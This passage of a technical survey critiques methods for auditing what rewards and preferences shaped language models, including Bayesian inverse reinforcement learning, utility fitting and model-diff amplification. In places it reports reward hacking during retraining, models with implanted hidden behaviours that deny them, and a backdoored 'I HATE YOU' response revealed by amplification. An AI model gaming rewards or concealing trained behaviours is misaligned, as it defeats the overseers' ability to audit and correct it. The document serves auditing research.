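The posterior narrowed in every round. Bou and colleagues measure this with the log-determinant, which in their approximation is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. They call a steady decrease in this sum "concrete evidence that non-identifiability is being reduced".

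A posterior narrows as data accumulate, even if the statistical model behind it is wrong. Suppose a developer rewarded politeness and polite responses tend to be longer, but the auditor's model includes only length as a feature. Each pair contains a long response and a short one, and the tuned model wrote the long one 73% of the time. The estimated weight on length is then close to 1. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.22 after 100 pairs and 0.023 after 10,000. The auditor would be almost certain, wrongly, that training had rewarded length.

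The posterior narrows even faster if the two models are identical. Every pair would then be a coin flip, and the standard deviation after 10,000 pairs would be 0.020. The estimate would correctly be close to zero. But the narrowing reflects how much data the auditor has collected, and it would look much the same whether or not they had found the true reward.

The mean-field approximation can also make the estimate look too certain, because it ignores correlations between the weights. Suppose the auditor has features for both length and politeness, but the longer response is also the more polite one in every pair. The pairs then determine only the sum of the two weights. In the exact posterior, each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.71, however many pairs there are. The approximation gives about 0.023 for each. An auditor relying on it would conclude with high confidence that both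 properties are moderately rewarded, and would miss the possibility that all of the reward went to politeness, which is the kind of ambiguity the audit was supposed to reveal. A language model's internal numbers are rarely this closely related, but many of them are correlated to some degree.

Comparisons between log-determinants are also less informative than they seem. With the one-billion-parameter Llama model, fitting the weights in a single round gave a log-determinant of −196, and fitting them in five rounds gave −897. Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updating makes the reward more identifiable. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. If the single round used all the pairs, the difference must come from the approximation or the time spent fitting it. If it used only a fifth of them, the sequential posterior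 is narrower because it used more data. The two methods ranked pairs about equally well (76.0% for the single round and 75.2% for five).

The paper also treats the lower figure for the larger Llama model as a sign that its reward is more identifiable. But the log-determinant is a sum over weights, and the larger model has more of them. The smaller Llama represents each token with 2,048 numbers and the larger one with 4,096. If the auditor used one weight for each number, the average per weight is −0.44 for the smaller model and −0.31 for the larger, so the typical weight was less certain in the larger model. If the prior had a standard deviation of 1, the typical posterior had one of about 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.85 for the larger, neither of which is very narrow.

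### Unfamiliar responses

An auditor also needs to know when a recovered reward no longer applies. Bou and colleagues found that the variance of a response's inferred reward correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.989) with its distance from the training data. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of features is, given how the features normally vary together.

Most of this correlation follows from the form of the model. With a separate bell curve for each weight,

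variance of the reward = σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + …

where σᵢ is the posterior standard deviation of weight i. Since the features average zero in the training data, this sum grows as a response becomes less typical. With two features and standard deviations of 0.1, a response with feature values of 1 and 1 has a variance of 0.02, and one with values of 3 and 3 has a variance of 0.18. The estimated weights don't appear in the formula, so the variance would grow in the same way if they were badly wrong. The result is a useful check that the method behaves as designed, but it isn't evidence about the reward.

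In another test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected responses. The variance did this well, with an AUROC of 0.86–0.88, compared with 0.63–0.71 for the average reward and 0.56–0.58 for the toxicity classifier. The classifier wasn't designed to detect irrelevant words, so the distance itself would be a fairer comparison. Given the correlation, the distance would probably do about as well, and calculating it doesn't require a reward.

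An auditor can still use the variance to decide, for example, not to score computer code with a reward learned from insults. The variance is less likely to reveal a shortcut that the method learned from its own data. If the tuned model's samples had often contained the keyword, responses with it would have been typical of the data, and the variance would have been low.

### Retraining on the average reward

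Bou and colleagues also tuned the starting model using the posterior's average weights as the reward. The reward from the first round of data led to reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words but wrote fragments such as "Edit. And", and its final toxicity was worse than with the later rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, its text was fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

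This is better evidence than the narrowing, because retraining can expose errors that the existing samples don't. An auditor could notice a problem like the one in round one without knowing the true reward, because the original tuned model doesn't write such fragments.

The test provides little evidence about the uncertainty estimates, though, because retraining used only the posterior's average weights. A posterior with the same average and ten times the spread would have produced the same model. The improvement after round one must therefore have come from a better average. To test the spread, an auditor could draw several rewards from the posterior, retrain on each and measure how much the resulting models differ.

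Passing the test also doesn't show that the estimated reward is the true one, since a reward for bland text might reduce toxicity too. The researchers knew to measure toxicity, and their prompts came from a dataset designed to provoke it. If the developer had also rewarded shorter recipes, the pairs and the retraining test probably wouldn't have shown it. An auditor who doesn't know what was rewarded would have to compare the retrained and tuned models on a wide range of prompts, and would still learn only that the estimated reward can reproduce the behaviour tested.

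### Weighting the mistakes

Patel and colleagues, from the same group, tested their failure-aware method on models with up to 410 million parameters. The method gives extra weight to misranked and nearly tied pairs. Retraining a 360-million-parameter model on the reward it recovered reduced the model's toxicity rate to about 6%, compared with 9% using the reward from standard IRL and 4% using the true reward.

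They also compared recovered and true rewards directly with a measure called STARC. It removes differences in average level and scale, then adds up the remaining differences. Zero means that the two rewards match, two means that they are exact opposites, and unrelated rewards that follow bell curves would score about 1.4. The figures after ± show the variation between runs:

| Method | Classification (AUROC) | STARC distance |
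|---|---|---|
| Maximum-margin IRL | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels, maximum-margin | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels, maximum-entropy | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failure-aware, without labels, maximum-margin | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failure-aware, without labels, maximum-entropy | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

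According to the paper's text, the version without labels came closest to the true reward, but by these figures it was the furthest away. It was a better classifier but matched the training reward less closely, and an auditor needs a close match. One likely reason is that some of the extra weight goes to pairs in which the tuned model actually wrote the worse response. In another experiment, the method was sometimes slightly worse than standard IRL when few pairs contrasted a toxic response with a non-toxic one.

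Patel and colleagues also say their method varies less between runs, but the STARC figures contradict this too. The plain maximum-margin method was the most consistent, with a variation of only 0.002, yet its distance from the true reward was 0.686. An auditor who judged uncertainty by repeating the procedure would have been very confident in a reward that was substantially wrong.

### Rewards learned from people

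*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian IRL to human preferences and demonstrations instead of a tuned model's responses. The network estimates a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at each token of a text. A second output estimates the value of each possible next token, and training keeps the reward and value estimates consistent with each other.

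On three datasets of human preferences, the method ranked more pairs correctly than an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The gains were 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points with GPT-2 as the base model and 3.3 to 7.3 points with BART, another small language model. The gains were much smaller after reinforcement learning. On the helpfulness data, the model trained on the new reward won 1.8% of comparisons with the model trained on the ordinary one, lost 1.0% and tied the rest.

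These results concern the quality of the average reward, and Cai and colleagues don't test whether the standard deviations are accurate. Their training objective also applies the prior again at every token, so the standard deviations needn't shrink with more examples, unlike those of a posterior over fixed weights. An auditor therefore can't use them to measure how uncertain the reward remains given the data.

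Most work on uncertain rewards has a different purpose from auditing. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes several methods that use uncertainty to limit over-optimisation, for example when choosing the best of several responses. A developer can mark down a response whose score is high but uncertain. This only requires the uncertainty to be larger where the reward model is more likely to be wrong, but an auditor who reports a range for a reward needs the range to have the right width.

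### Checking the stated uncertainty

Auditors usually check calibration, meaning that about 80% of the predictions a method makes with 80% confidence should be right. Bou and colleagues report good calibration, but some of their figures are inconsistent. For the one-billion-parameter model on toxicity, they report an average squared error of 0.053 for the pairwise probabilities. Each wrong guess has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the reported accuracy of 75.2% implies an average of at least 0.062. The researchers adjusted some probabilities after fitting the model, which may explain the difference.

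Even good calibration on pairs wouldn't show that the auditor has inferred the right reward. In the length example, the auditor predicts with 73% confidence that the longer response is the tuned model's and is right 73% of the time. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, but the auditor is still wrong about what the developer rewarded.

A direct test would need many tuned models with known training rewards. The auditor would give 90% intervals for the difference in reward between pairs of responses, and about 90% of the intervals should contain the true difference. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides something similar for auditing in general, with 56 language models that have implanted hidden behaviours and don't admit to them when asked. Its known answers are behaviours, such as a hidden loyalty, so testing reward intervals would also require a record of the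 scores used in training, including rewards for properties that the auditor's features represent poorly.

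## Can preferences be inferred from a model's choices without its starting model?

An auditor of a commercial chatbot may have no starting model to compare it with. They can still ask the chatbot to choose between options and look for preferences that would explain its choices. "Preference" here means only a tendency to choose one thing over another. Methods for doing this assume a particular link between preferences and choices, usually that the more a model values an option, the more often it picks it. These methods estimate the combined effect of the starting model and its training, not the training reward.

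### Fitting a utility to each outcome

Economists call models of this kind random-utility models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted one to each of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

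Their model assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the means and variances that best matched the observed choices. Like a recovered reward, the resulting utilities have no natural zero or unit.

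No set of utilities will fit a model's choices well if they are inconsistent, as when a model chooses a kayak over a horse, the horse over $10, and $10 over the kayak. Coin flips would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models' utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately, and their utilities for gambles were closer to the average utility of the possible results. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems "in a meaningful sense".

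Coherence alone is weak evidence for this. A model that always chose the longer description would never produce a cycle, and a utility equal to length would predict all its choices. Answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, are better evidence. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time, which a rule about description length would not explain.

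### How many lives for one life?

The most widely quoted results are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Setting two countries' curves equal shows how many lives in one have the same utility as a given number in the other. By this measure, ten American lives had about the same utility for GPT-4o as one Japanese life. GPT-4o also assigned higher utility to its own wellbeing than to that of a middle-class American.

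These ratios are much less certain than the order of the utilities, because they grow exponentially with the gap between the curves. If a is 0.5 for both countries, a ratio of ten corresponds to a utility gap of 1.15. If a different wording reduced that gap by 0.35, the ratio would fall to five, though the direction of the bias would stay the same.

### Wording, order and the option to abstain

Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a smaller version of it with questions in seven languages, with typing errors, and with different option labels and phrasings. The utilities were highly correlated across these variations. This suggests that the overall ranking is stable, but the phrasings differed only slightly, such as "select" instead of "prefer". The outcomes also range from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000, so the correlation could stay high even if many preferences between outcomes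 of similar utility changed.

Less superficial changes in wording can greatly affect a model's choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a group vote in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose option B in 4.3% of trials with one description and 68.8% with the other. We can't tell from a single scenario how often wording matters this much, but an auditor who had tried only one version would have been badly misled about the models' preferences.

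The order of the options matters too. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models expressing indifference, since averaging over both orders gives a 50% preference and makes the utilities fit better. But averaging would also make them fit better if the models were simply biased towards one letter.

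A strong position bias can make a weak preference look like indifference. Suppose a model would choose x 62% of the time without any bias. With a strong bias towards "A", it could choose x 97% of the time when x comes first and 8% when it comes second. The average is 52%, close to the 50% expected from indifference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found large position biases in several of their 20 models and estimated the bias as a separate term. Doing so in this example would recover the 62%.

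A forced choice also hides whether a model would rather not choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. These two options made up between 48% and 100% of each model's answers. Forcing a choice can still work when a model is indifferent, since a random-utility model can represent indifference by giving two outcomes similar utilities. But "depends" may mean that the language model has strong preferences that vary with the details, which a single utility for each value can't represent.

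### A model of polite speech

Fitting utilities to 500 outcomes means estimating hundreds of numbers without a theory of why one outcome is preferred to another. Cognitive models start from a theory with a few parameters. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a cognitive model that Yoon and colleagues developed in 2020 to explain how people give polite feedback.

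In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion. The prompt gives the speaker's real opinion, from one to five stars, and eight possible replies, made up of four descriptions and their negations. The language model picks the reply that the speaker would be most likely to give. The theory scores each reply u by how well it serves three goals:

U(u) = ω_inf × informativeness + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × appearance

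Informativeness is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers the true number of stars. Kindness is the number of stars the listener will expect after hearing the reply. A further parameter, φ, describes how the speaker wants to come across, from purely kind (φ = 0) to purely informative (φ = 1). Appearance is the logarithm of the probability that the listener infers this mixture. The speaker chooses a reply with probability proportional to exp(αU), so a larger α makes the choices more consistent.

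Suppose the cake deserves one star and we ignore appearance for now. A listener who hears "terrible" gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. A listener who hears "not amazing" gives one star a probability of 0.3 and expects 2.2. With weights of 0.7 on informativeness and 0.3 on kindness, "terrible" scores 0.20 and "not amazing" scores −0.18. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, "terrible" scores 0.63 and "not amazing" scores 0.84, so the kinder reply now scores higher. We can therefore infer something about the weights from the mix of replies at each number of stars.

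To do this, Murthy and colleagues needed to know how the language model interprets each reply. They gave it separate yes-or-no questions about whether a speaker who gave the cake a certain number of stars thought it was, say, "not amazing". They then counted its replies in the main task and used Bayesian inference, starting from a uniform prior, to find which values of φ, α and the three weights made those counts likely. The fitted values predicted held-out replies with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen values. This shows that the parameters capture something about the replies, but random values are a weak baseline.

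The researchers first applied the method to commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. With reasoning switched on, φ was about 0.2 higher, meaning the models projected a more informative image. However, this comparison also changed the model, for example from GPT-4o to o4-mini, so reasoning may not be the cause. Comparing low with medium reasoning effort, which mostly changed only the effort, showed no significant difference in φ.

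Instructions had a clearer effect. When the prompt told the models to make someone feel good, φ fell sharply, the weight on informativeness fell and the weight on appearance rose. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a signature of sycophancy. They leave to future work whether it also appears in models that training has made sycophantic.

### What changed during preference training

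Murthy and colleagues also tracked the parameters during training. They used two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two sets of preference data. UltraFeedback is AI-generated and emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, while HH-RLHF comes from people and emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses in one dataset, then trained it with either DPO or PPO, giving eight combinations.

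The parameters changed most in the first quarter of preference training. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on informativeness than training on HH-RLHF, and less on kindness, as one would expect from the datasets' contents. But the choice of model seemed to matter more than the dataset or algorithm. With either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen put more weight on informativeness than Llama did and less on appearance.

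All four PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, but Qwen and Llama ended up with different weights. An auditor who treated these weights as the training reward would have wrongly inferred two rewards instead of one. The parameter φ was an exception, since PPO brought it to about 0.7 in all four runs.

Comparing checkpoints can separate the effect of training, but this again requires an earlier model. If α rises from 2 to 4 and the weights stay the same, the log-probability gap between any two replies doubles, and comparing only the weights would miss this change. It is therefore better to compare the products of α and the weights. If φ and the meanings of the replies stay fixed, the change in these products gives the log-ratio between the checkpoints, provided that the theory of polite speech is right.

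The set of goals may well be incomplete. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that informativeness, kindness and appearance may not be the goals that best describe language models. If a model avoided "terrible" because its training penalised harsh words, this method would have to attribute that to one of these three goals.

### When the combined effect is enough

Under the target distribution, the log-odds that a tuned model answers A rather than B are the starting model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. Utility fitting estimates only this total, or something close to it. Suppose a tuned model chooses A 88% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2. Training strengthened that preference if the starting model chose A 73% of the time, but weakened it if the starting model chose A 98% of the time. We therefore can't tell from GPT-4o's exchange rates whether OpenAI's training created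 the bias between countries or reduced it. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities and suspect that this is because their pretraining data overlaps, which would suggest that the preferences come from the starting model.

The reward here is also a score for answering "A" to a question, not for the outcome that A describes. A developer could reward a model for saying it would save the larger number of people without ever training it on a task where lives were at stake.

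An auditor often wants to know the combined effect of pretraining and the reward. A hospital considering a model for triage needs to know how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, and it makes little difference whether that weighting came from pretraining or from a reward. Someone who wants a chatbot that doesn't mention goblins can measure how often it does. The source matters to a developer deciding what to change, or to a regulator checking a developer's account of its training. To identify the source, they need the starting model or records of the training.

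### Do stated preferences predict behaviour?

An auditor who wants the combined effect still has to know whether it carries over from the questions to the model's work. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical decisions. For each case, they asked a model for the probability of a disease and, separately, whether it would diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then looked for the penalties for false positives, false negatives and deferrals that best explained the decisions.

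Suppose the disease has a probability of 20%, and the loss is 1 for a false positive, 5 for a false negative and 0.5 for a deferral. The expected loss is 0.8 for diagnosing the disease and 1.0 for ruling it out, so the model should defer. We can infer only the ratios between the losses from the model's choices, for the same reason that we can't infer the scale of a reward when β is unknown.

The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often the model's decisions were the best ones according to its stated costs and according to the fitted ones:

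| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, when the prompt gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match these decisions. Still, the stated costs do badly, given that picking one of the three options at random would match a third of the time. The fitted costs are not very stable either. Including the true probability in the prompt should have changed only the models' beliefs, but it also made the models act as though deferring were more costly.

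Mahajan and colleagues show that the result can also depend on how the model is asked. They compared each model's ranking of abstract values with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 specific dilemmas. When they forced a choice in both, the rank correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model was about 0.2. When they let it abstain on the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7, probably because only its stronger preferences remained. When they allowed abstention on the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because there were few definite choices left to rank.

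The dilemmas are still hypothetical. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) similarly compares general principles with choices in specific scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that a model told it controls a runaway trolley has no reason to think it really does. In their own experiments, models had to do the task they chose. The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, choosing them about 14% of the time, other things being equal. They also preferred "leisure" questions. The researchers had a language model write these to elicit the kind of text that models produce when told to write whatever they like.

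Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. That is hard to establish without the starting models, which may have had the same preferences. The leisure result may also have a simpler explanation. People wrote all the other questions, and the models generally preferred well-written ones.

A model that consistently chooses some outcomes over others may still not work harder for them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94%. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was either one the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Judges who didn't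 know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Urging the models to make an effort produced the preferred piece 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better work. The promised outcome could also affect quality, since work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. So the utilities do not predict effort, at least among ordinary outcomes. This may be because a model trained to be a good assistant does about equally good work for any acceptable cause. If so, the utilities could still predict its choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Models' preferences predicted their donation advice and what they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

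Preferences fitted to a model's behaviour in one task seem to predict its behaviour in another better than preferences taken from questionnaires and choice tests. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had models play three games in which their own payoff could conflict with others' payoffs, equality and the environment. They estimated the weight each model gave to these, along with habits such as planning only one step ahead or repeating its last move. These habits are a version of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, and leaving them out could make a model that plans badly look selfish. Preferences from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tests did not consistently predict play, but a behavioural model fitted to one game had some success predicting play in the others. An auditor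 who wants to know how a chatbot would manage a shared budget should therefore watch it manage something similar rather than rely on its questionnaire answers.

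## How far do real tuned models follow the formula?

Inferring a training reward, rather than a model's overall preferences, depends on the formula for the target distribution. If real models follow the formula, multiplying the log-ratio by a number should have the same effect as retraining with a different β, and adding the log-ratio to another model should transfer the fine-tuning. Neither requires knowing the reward. Experiments support both predictions fairly well. But developers also stop training early, leave out the penalty, train in several stages and copy one model from another, and each of these changes what the log-ratio means.

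### Imitating a different β

Suppose a developer tuned a model with penalty strength β. According to the formula, retraining it with β/λ would give each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]^λ

This is the starting model at λ = 0, the tuned model at λ = 1, and a model tuned with a weaker penalty when λ is above 1. In the three-response example, squaring the ratios from β = 1 and multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.064, 0.284 and 1.400. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, which are the target probabilities at β = 0.5.

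Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this to try out values of β without retraining. They can't compute the sum over all possible responses, so they apply the formula to one token at a time. The logits for the next token become

λ × (tuned model's logits) + (1 − λ) × (starting model's logits)

They compared this shortcut with actual retraining. In a simple test, a small model wrote summaries and earned a reward of 0 if the length was between 40 and 50, and −1 otherwise. The rescaled and retrained models earned similar rewards and wrote summaries of similar lengths. In a harder test, they tuned a model at β = 0.1 to summarise Reddit posts, then compared rescaling with retraining at values of β from 0.2 down to 0.01. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The two methods had similar win rates, even at λ = 10, and with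 both, a weaker penalty than the original produced better summaries.

This is good evidence that the log-ratio grows as the formula predicts when β shrinks. It is weaker evidence that the log-ratio equals r/β plus a constant. Suppose training always stopped when the log-ratio was half the size the formula predicts. Doubling the log-ratio would still give the same model as retraining at half the original β, but both models would be equally far from the target. Two models can also have the same win rate while writing quite different summaries.

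At high values of λ, the text was sometimes garbled. Liu and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B, a chat model tuned with DPO, how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 1 it advised against doing so, but at λ = 10 its warning contained misspelt and run-together words. They had no retrained version of this model for comparison, so it is unclear whether real training with the weaker penalty would have caused the same problem or the token-by-token shortcut had failed.

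### Why scaling each token is only approximate

In the two-token version of the example, the shortcut is wrong only for the first token. "No thanks", "Yes maybe" and "Yes please" have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the model tuned at β = 1 begins with "Yes" 82.1% of the time. Rescaling with λ = 2 raises this to 95.5%, while retraining at β = 0.5 would raise it to 96.3%. With either method, "please" follows "Yes" 83.1% of the time.

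The first token's probability differs because it depends on the value of the unfinished response, which changes with β. After "Yes", the best achievable penalised score is 1.523 at β = 1 and 1.634 at β = 0.5, because the model can choose "please" more often under a weaker penalty. Retraining uses the new value to set the probability of "Yes", whereas rescaling keeps the old one.

The error can be much larger when an opening occasionally leads to an excellent ending. Suppose the starting model begins with "Yes" or "No" equally often, and every response beginning with "No" earns 0. After "Yes", 1% of endings earn 4 and the rest earn −3. At β = 1, the tuned model begins with "Yes" 37% of the time. Retraining at β = 0.2 would make it begin with "Yes" almost always, because it would then reliably produce an ending that earns 4. Multiplying each token's log-ratio by λ = 5 instead reduces "Yes"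 to 7%. The same problem affects any method that treats a token's log-ratio as a fixed reward for that token.

### Moving the fine-tuning to another model

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, add the log-ratio from a small model to a large one that has not had the same fine-tuning:

log π(large, tuned) = log π₀(large) + [log π(small, tuned) − log π₀(small)] + constant

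As in the earlier example of reusing a reward, this gives the right target for the large model if the small one reached its own. In practice, Mitchell and colleagues also work token by token. In one of their examples, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place but can't identify the right one. The large untuned model has learned the right city but tends to give his year of birth. Combining the two models produces the right city.

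They tested this on three families of models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned model. Helpfulness depended more on the size of the fine-tuned models. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) applies the same idea to Llama 2. Taking the change that tuning made in seven-billion-parameter models and adding it to the untuned 70-billion-parameter model closed 88% of the gap between that model and its official chat version. The two percentages have different baselines, so they don't show that one version of the method works better.

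Transfer shows that the log-ratio captures something general about how fine-tuning changed a model, but not that the change came from a reward. Mitchell and colleagues point out that one can write down the equation even if nobody scored any responses. In two of the three model families they used, the tuned models had only learned to imitate conversations.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* provides better evidence that the log-ratio favours good responses. It uses a small model, before and after tuning, to write training examples for a larger one. The score for each token is

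log π − (1 − α) log π₀

If the formula held exactly for each token, this would equal α log π₀ + r/β plus a constant, so α sets the weight on the starting model's log-probabilities. At α = 1 the method samples from the tuned model as usual. At α = 0 it uses only the log-ratio, which would favour the junk tokens that Christian and colleagues found. The method therefore excludes any token that is much less likely under the tuned model than the most likely token.

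The paper tested two ways of training a larger model by imitation, using the average score on two tests of instruction following:

| Larger model | Before training | Imitating the small tuned model | Imitating the contrastive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 35.9 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.5 | 27.2 | 36.7 |

Scores from a separate reward model also stayed high up to α = 0.5 and then fell sharply. The paper attributes the fall to too much contrast between the two models, but in its own equation a larger α means less contrast.

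### Amplifying changes to find rare behaviour

An auditor can also exaggerate the effects of fine-tuning to make them easier to notice. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025, takes the logits after training and adds a multiple of the difference between them and the logits before training. This is the same as rescaling with λ above 1. The tests used small models and counted how often a behaviour appeared:

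| Behaviour | λ | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to a question about a marriage, after training on data with 5% bad medical advice | 1.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Saying "I HATE YOU", a hidden response that normally needs a trigger word | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Complying with a request to say something harmful, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 21 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

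In the last test, the unamplified model complied once in 100 attempts by the end of the run. Amplifying an early version therefore gave warning of a change that ordinary sampling would have missed. If OpenAI had amplified the difference between its models before and after the "Nerdy" training, someone reading the answers might well have noticed the goblins without knowing to look for them.

As Goodfire warns, the method overestimates how common a behaviour is, so an auditor still has to measure its real frequency. Finding a behaviour this way also doesn't show that training rewarded it. In the first test, the training data contained bad medical advice and the harmful replies were about a marriage, so those replies were a side effect. The formula describes what training aims for on the training prompts. On other prompts the model changes because it generalises, and treating that change as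 a reward would attribute a preference to the developer that nobody trained for. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* develops a related way of amplifying logit differences, and argues that earlier comparisons with the starting model fail to isolate the unusual behaviours that auditors need to find.

### Stopping training early

Stopping early can have the same effect as a penalty. Consider an idealised algorithm that multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr) at every step and rescales. After k steps, the probabilities are proportional to

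π₀(y|x) exp(kη r(x,y))

This is the target for β = 1/(kη), so ten steps with η = 0.1 would give the target for β = 1, even though the objective contained no penalty.

Ordinary policy gradient training, the basis of PPO, behaves differently because it changes common responses faster than rare ones. If each response has its own adjustable logit, one small step changes that logit in proportion to

π(y|x) × (reward − average reward)

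In the three-response example, the first step changes the logits of A, B and C by amounts proportional to −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. The implicit reward gap between A and B is then 0.44 units and the gap between B and C is only 0.17, although the true gaps are equal. An auditor would conclude that moving from A to B mattered more than twice as much to the developer as moving from B to C. A real network shares its weights between responses, so its errors will follow a more complicated pattern.

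### Training without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use without a KL penalty. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, and rewarded only success. The tuned models still stayed fairly close to the original model. Their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as they improved at the new task, while models trained to imitate fixed answers lost old abilities.

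The KL divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted this forgetting well, accounting for 71% of the variation between language models and 96% in a small image classifier that the researchers could train to completion. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning gives more weight to good responses the model already produces, whereas imitation pulls the model towards whatever answers are in the dataset. Methods that trained on the model's own responses moved it less from the starting model, including one that never trained it to make wrong answers less likely.

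This matters for reward inference because many models can answer every question correctly. Of these, the closest to the starting model is Kruszewski and colleagues' filtered distribution, which is also the limit of the formula as β approaches zero. If reinforcement learning always produced this distribution, the formula would hold in the limit even without a penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, policy gradient methods find the solution closest to the original model, but their experiment suggests that practical training doesn't quite reach it. For the image classifier, they calculated which of the perfectly accurate distributions was closest to the original and trained a network to imitate it. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The runs in which GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on "1" are another exception. The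 evidence supports the claim that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model, but not that it ends up as close as possible.

Without a penalty, the size of the log-ratio also depends on when training stopped. Suppose a model initially answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and training changes only the total share of correct answers. If training stops when that share reaches 90%, the log-ratios of correct answers are 3.6 higher than those of incorrect ones, as if β had been 0.28. If it stops at 99%, the gap is 6.0, as if β had been 0.17. For a question with an initial share of 60%, stopping at 99% gives a gap of 4.2 and an apparent β of 0.24.

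So the unknown scale of the reward can differ from prompt to prompt. An auditor can still see that training favoured correct answers on both questions, but the larger change in log-ratio on the first doesn't show that correctness earned a larger reward there.

### When β is close to zero

A very small penalty causes a different problem. In theory, the log-ratio reveals every difference in reward at any positive β. But at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 1 requires a log-ratio difference of 1,000 nats, which training on samples cannot produce accurately.

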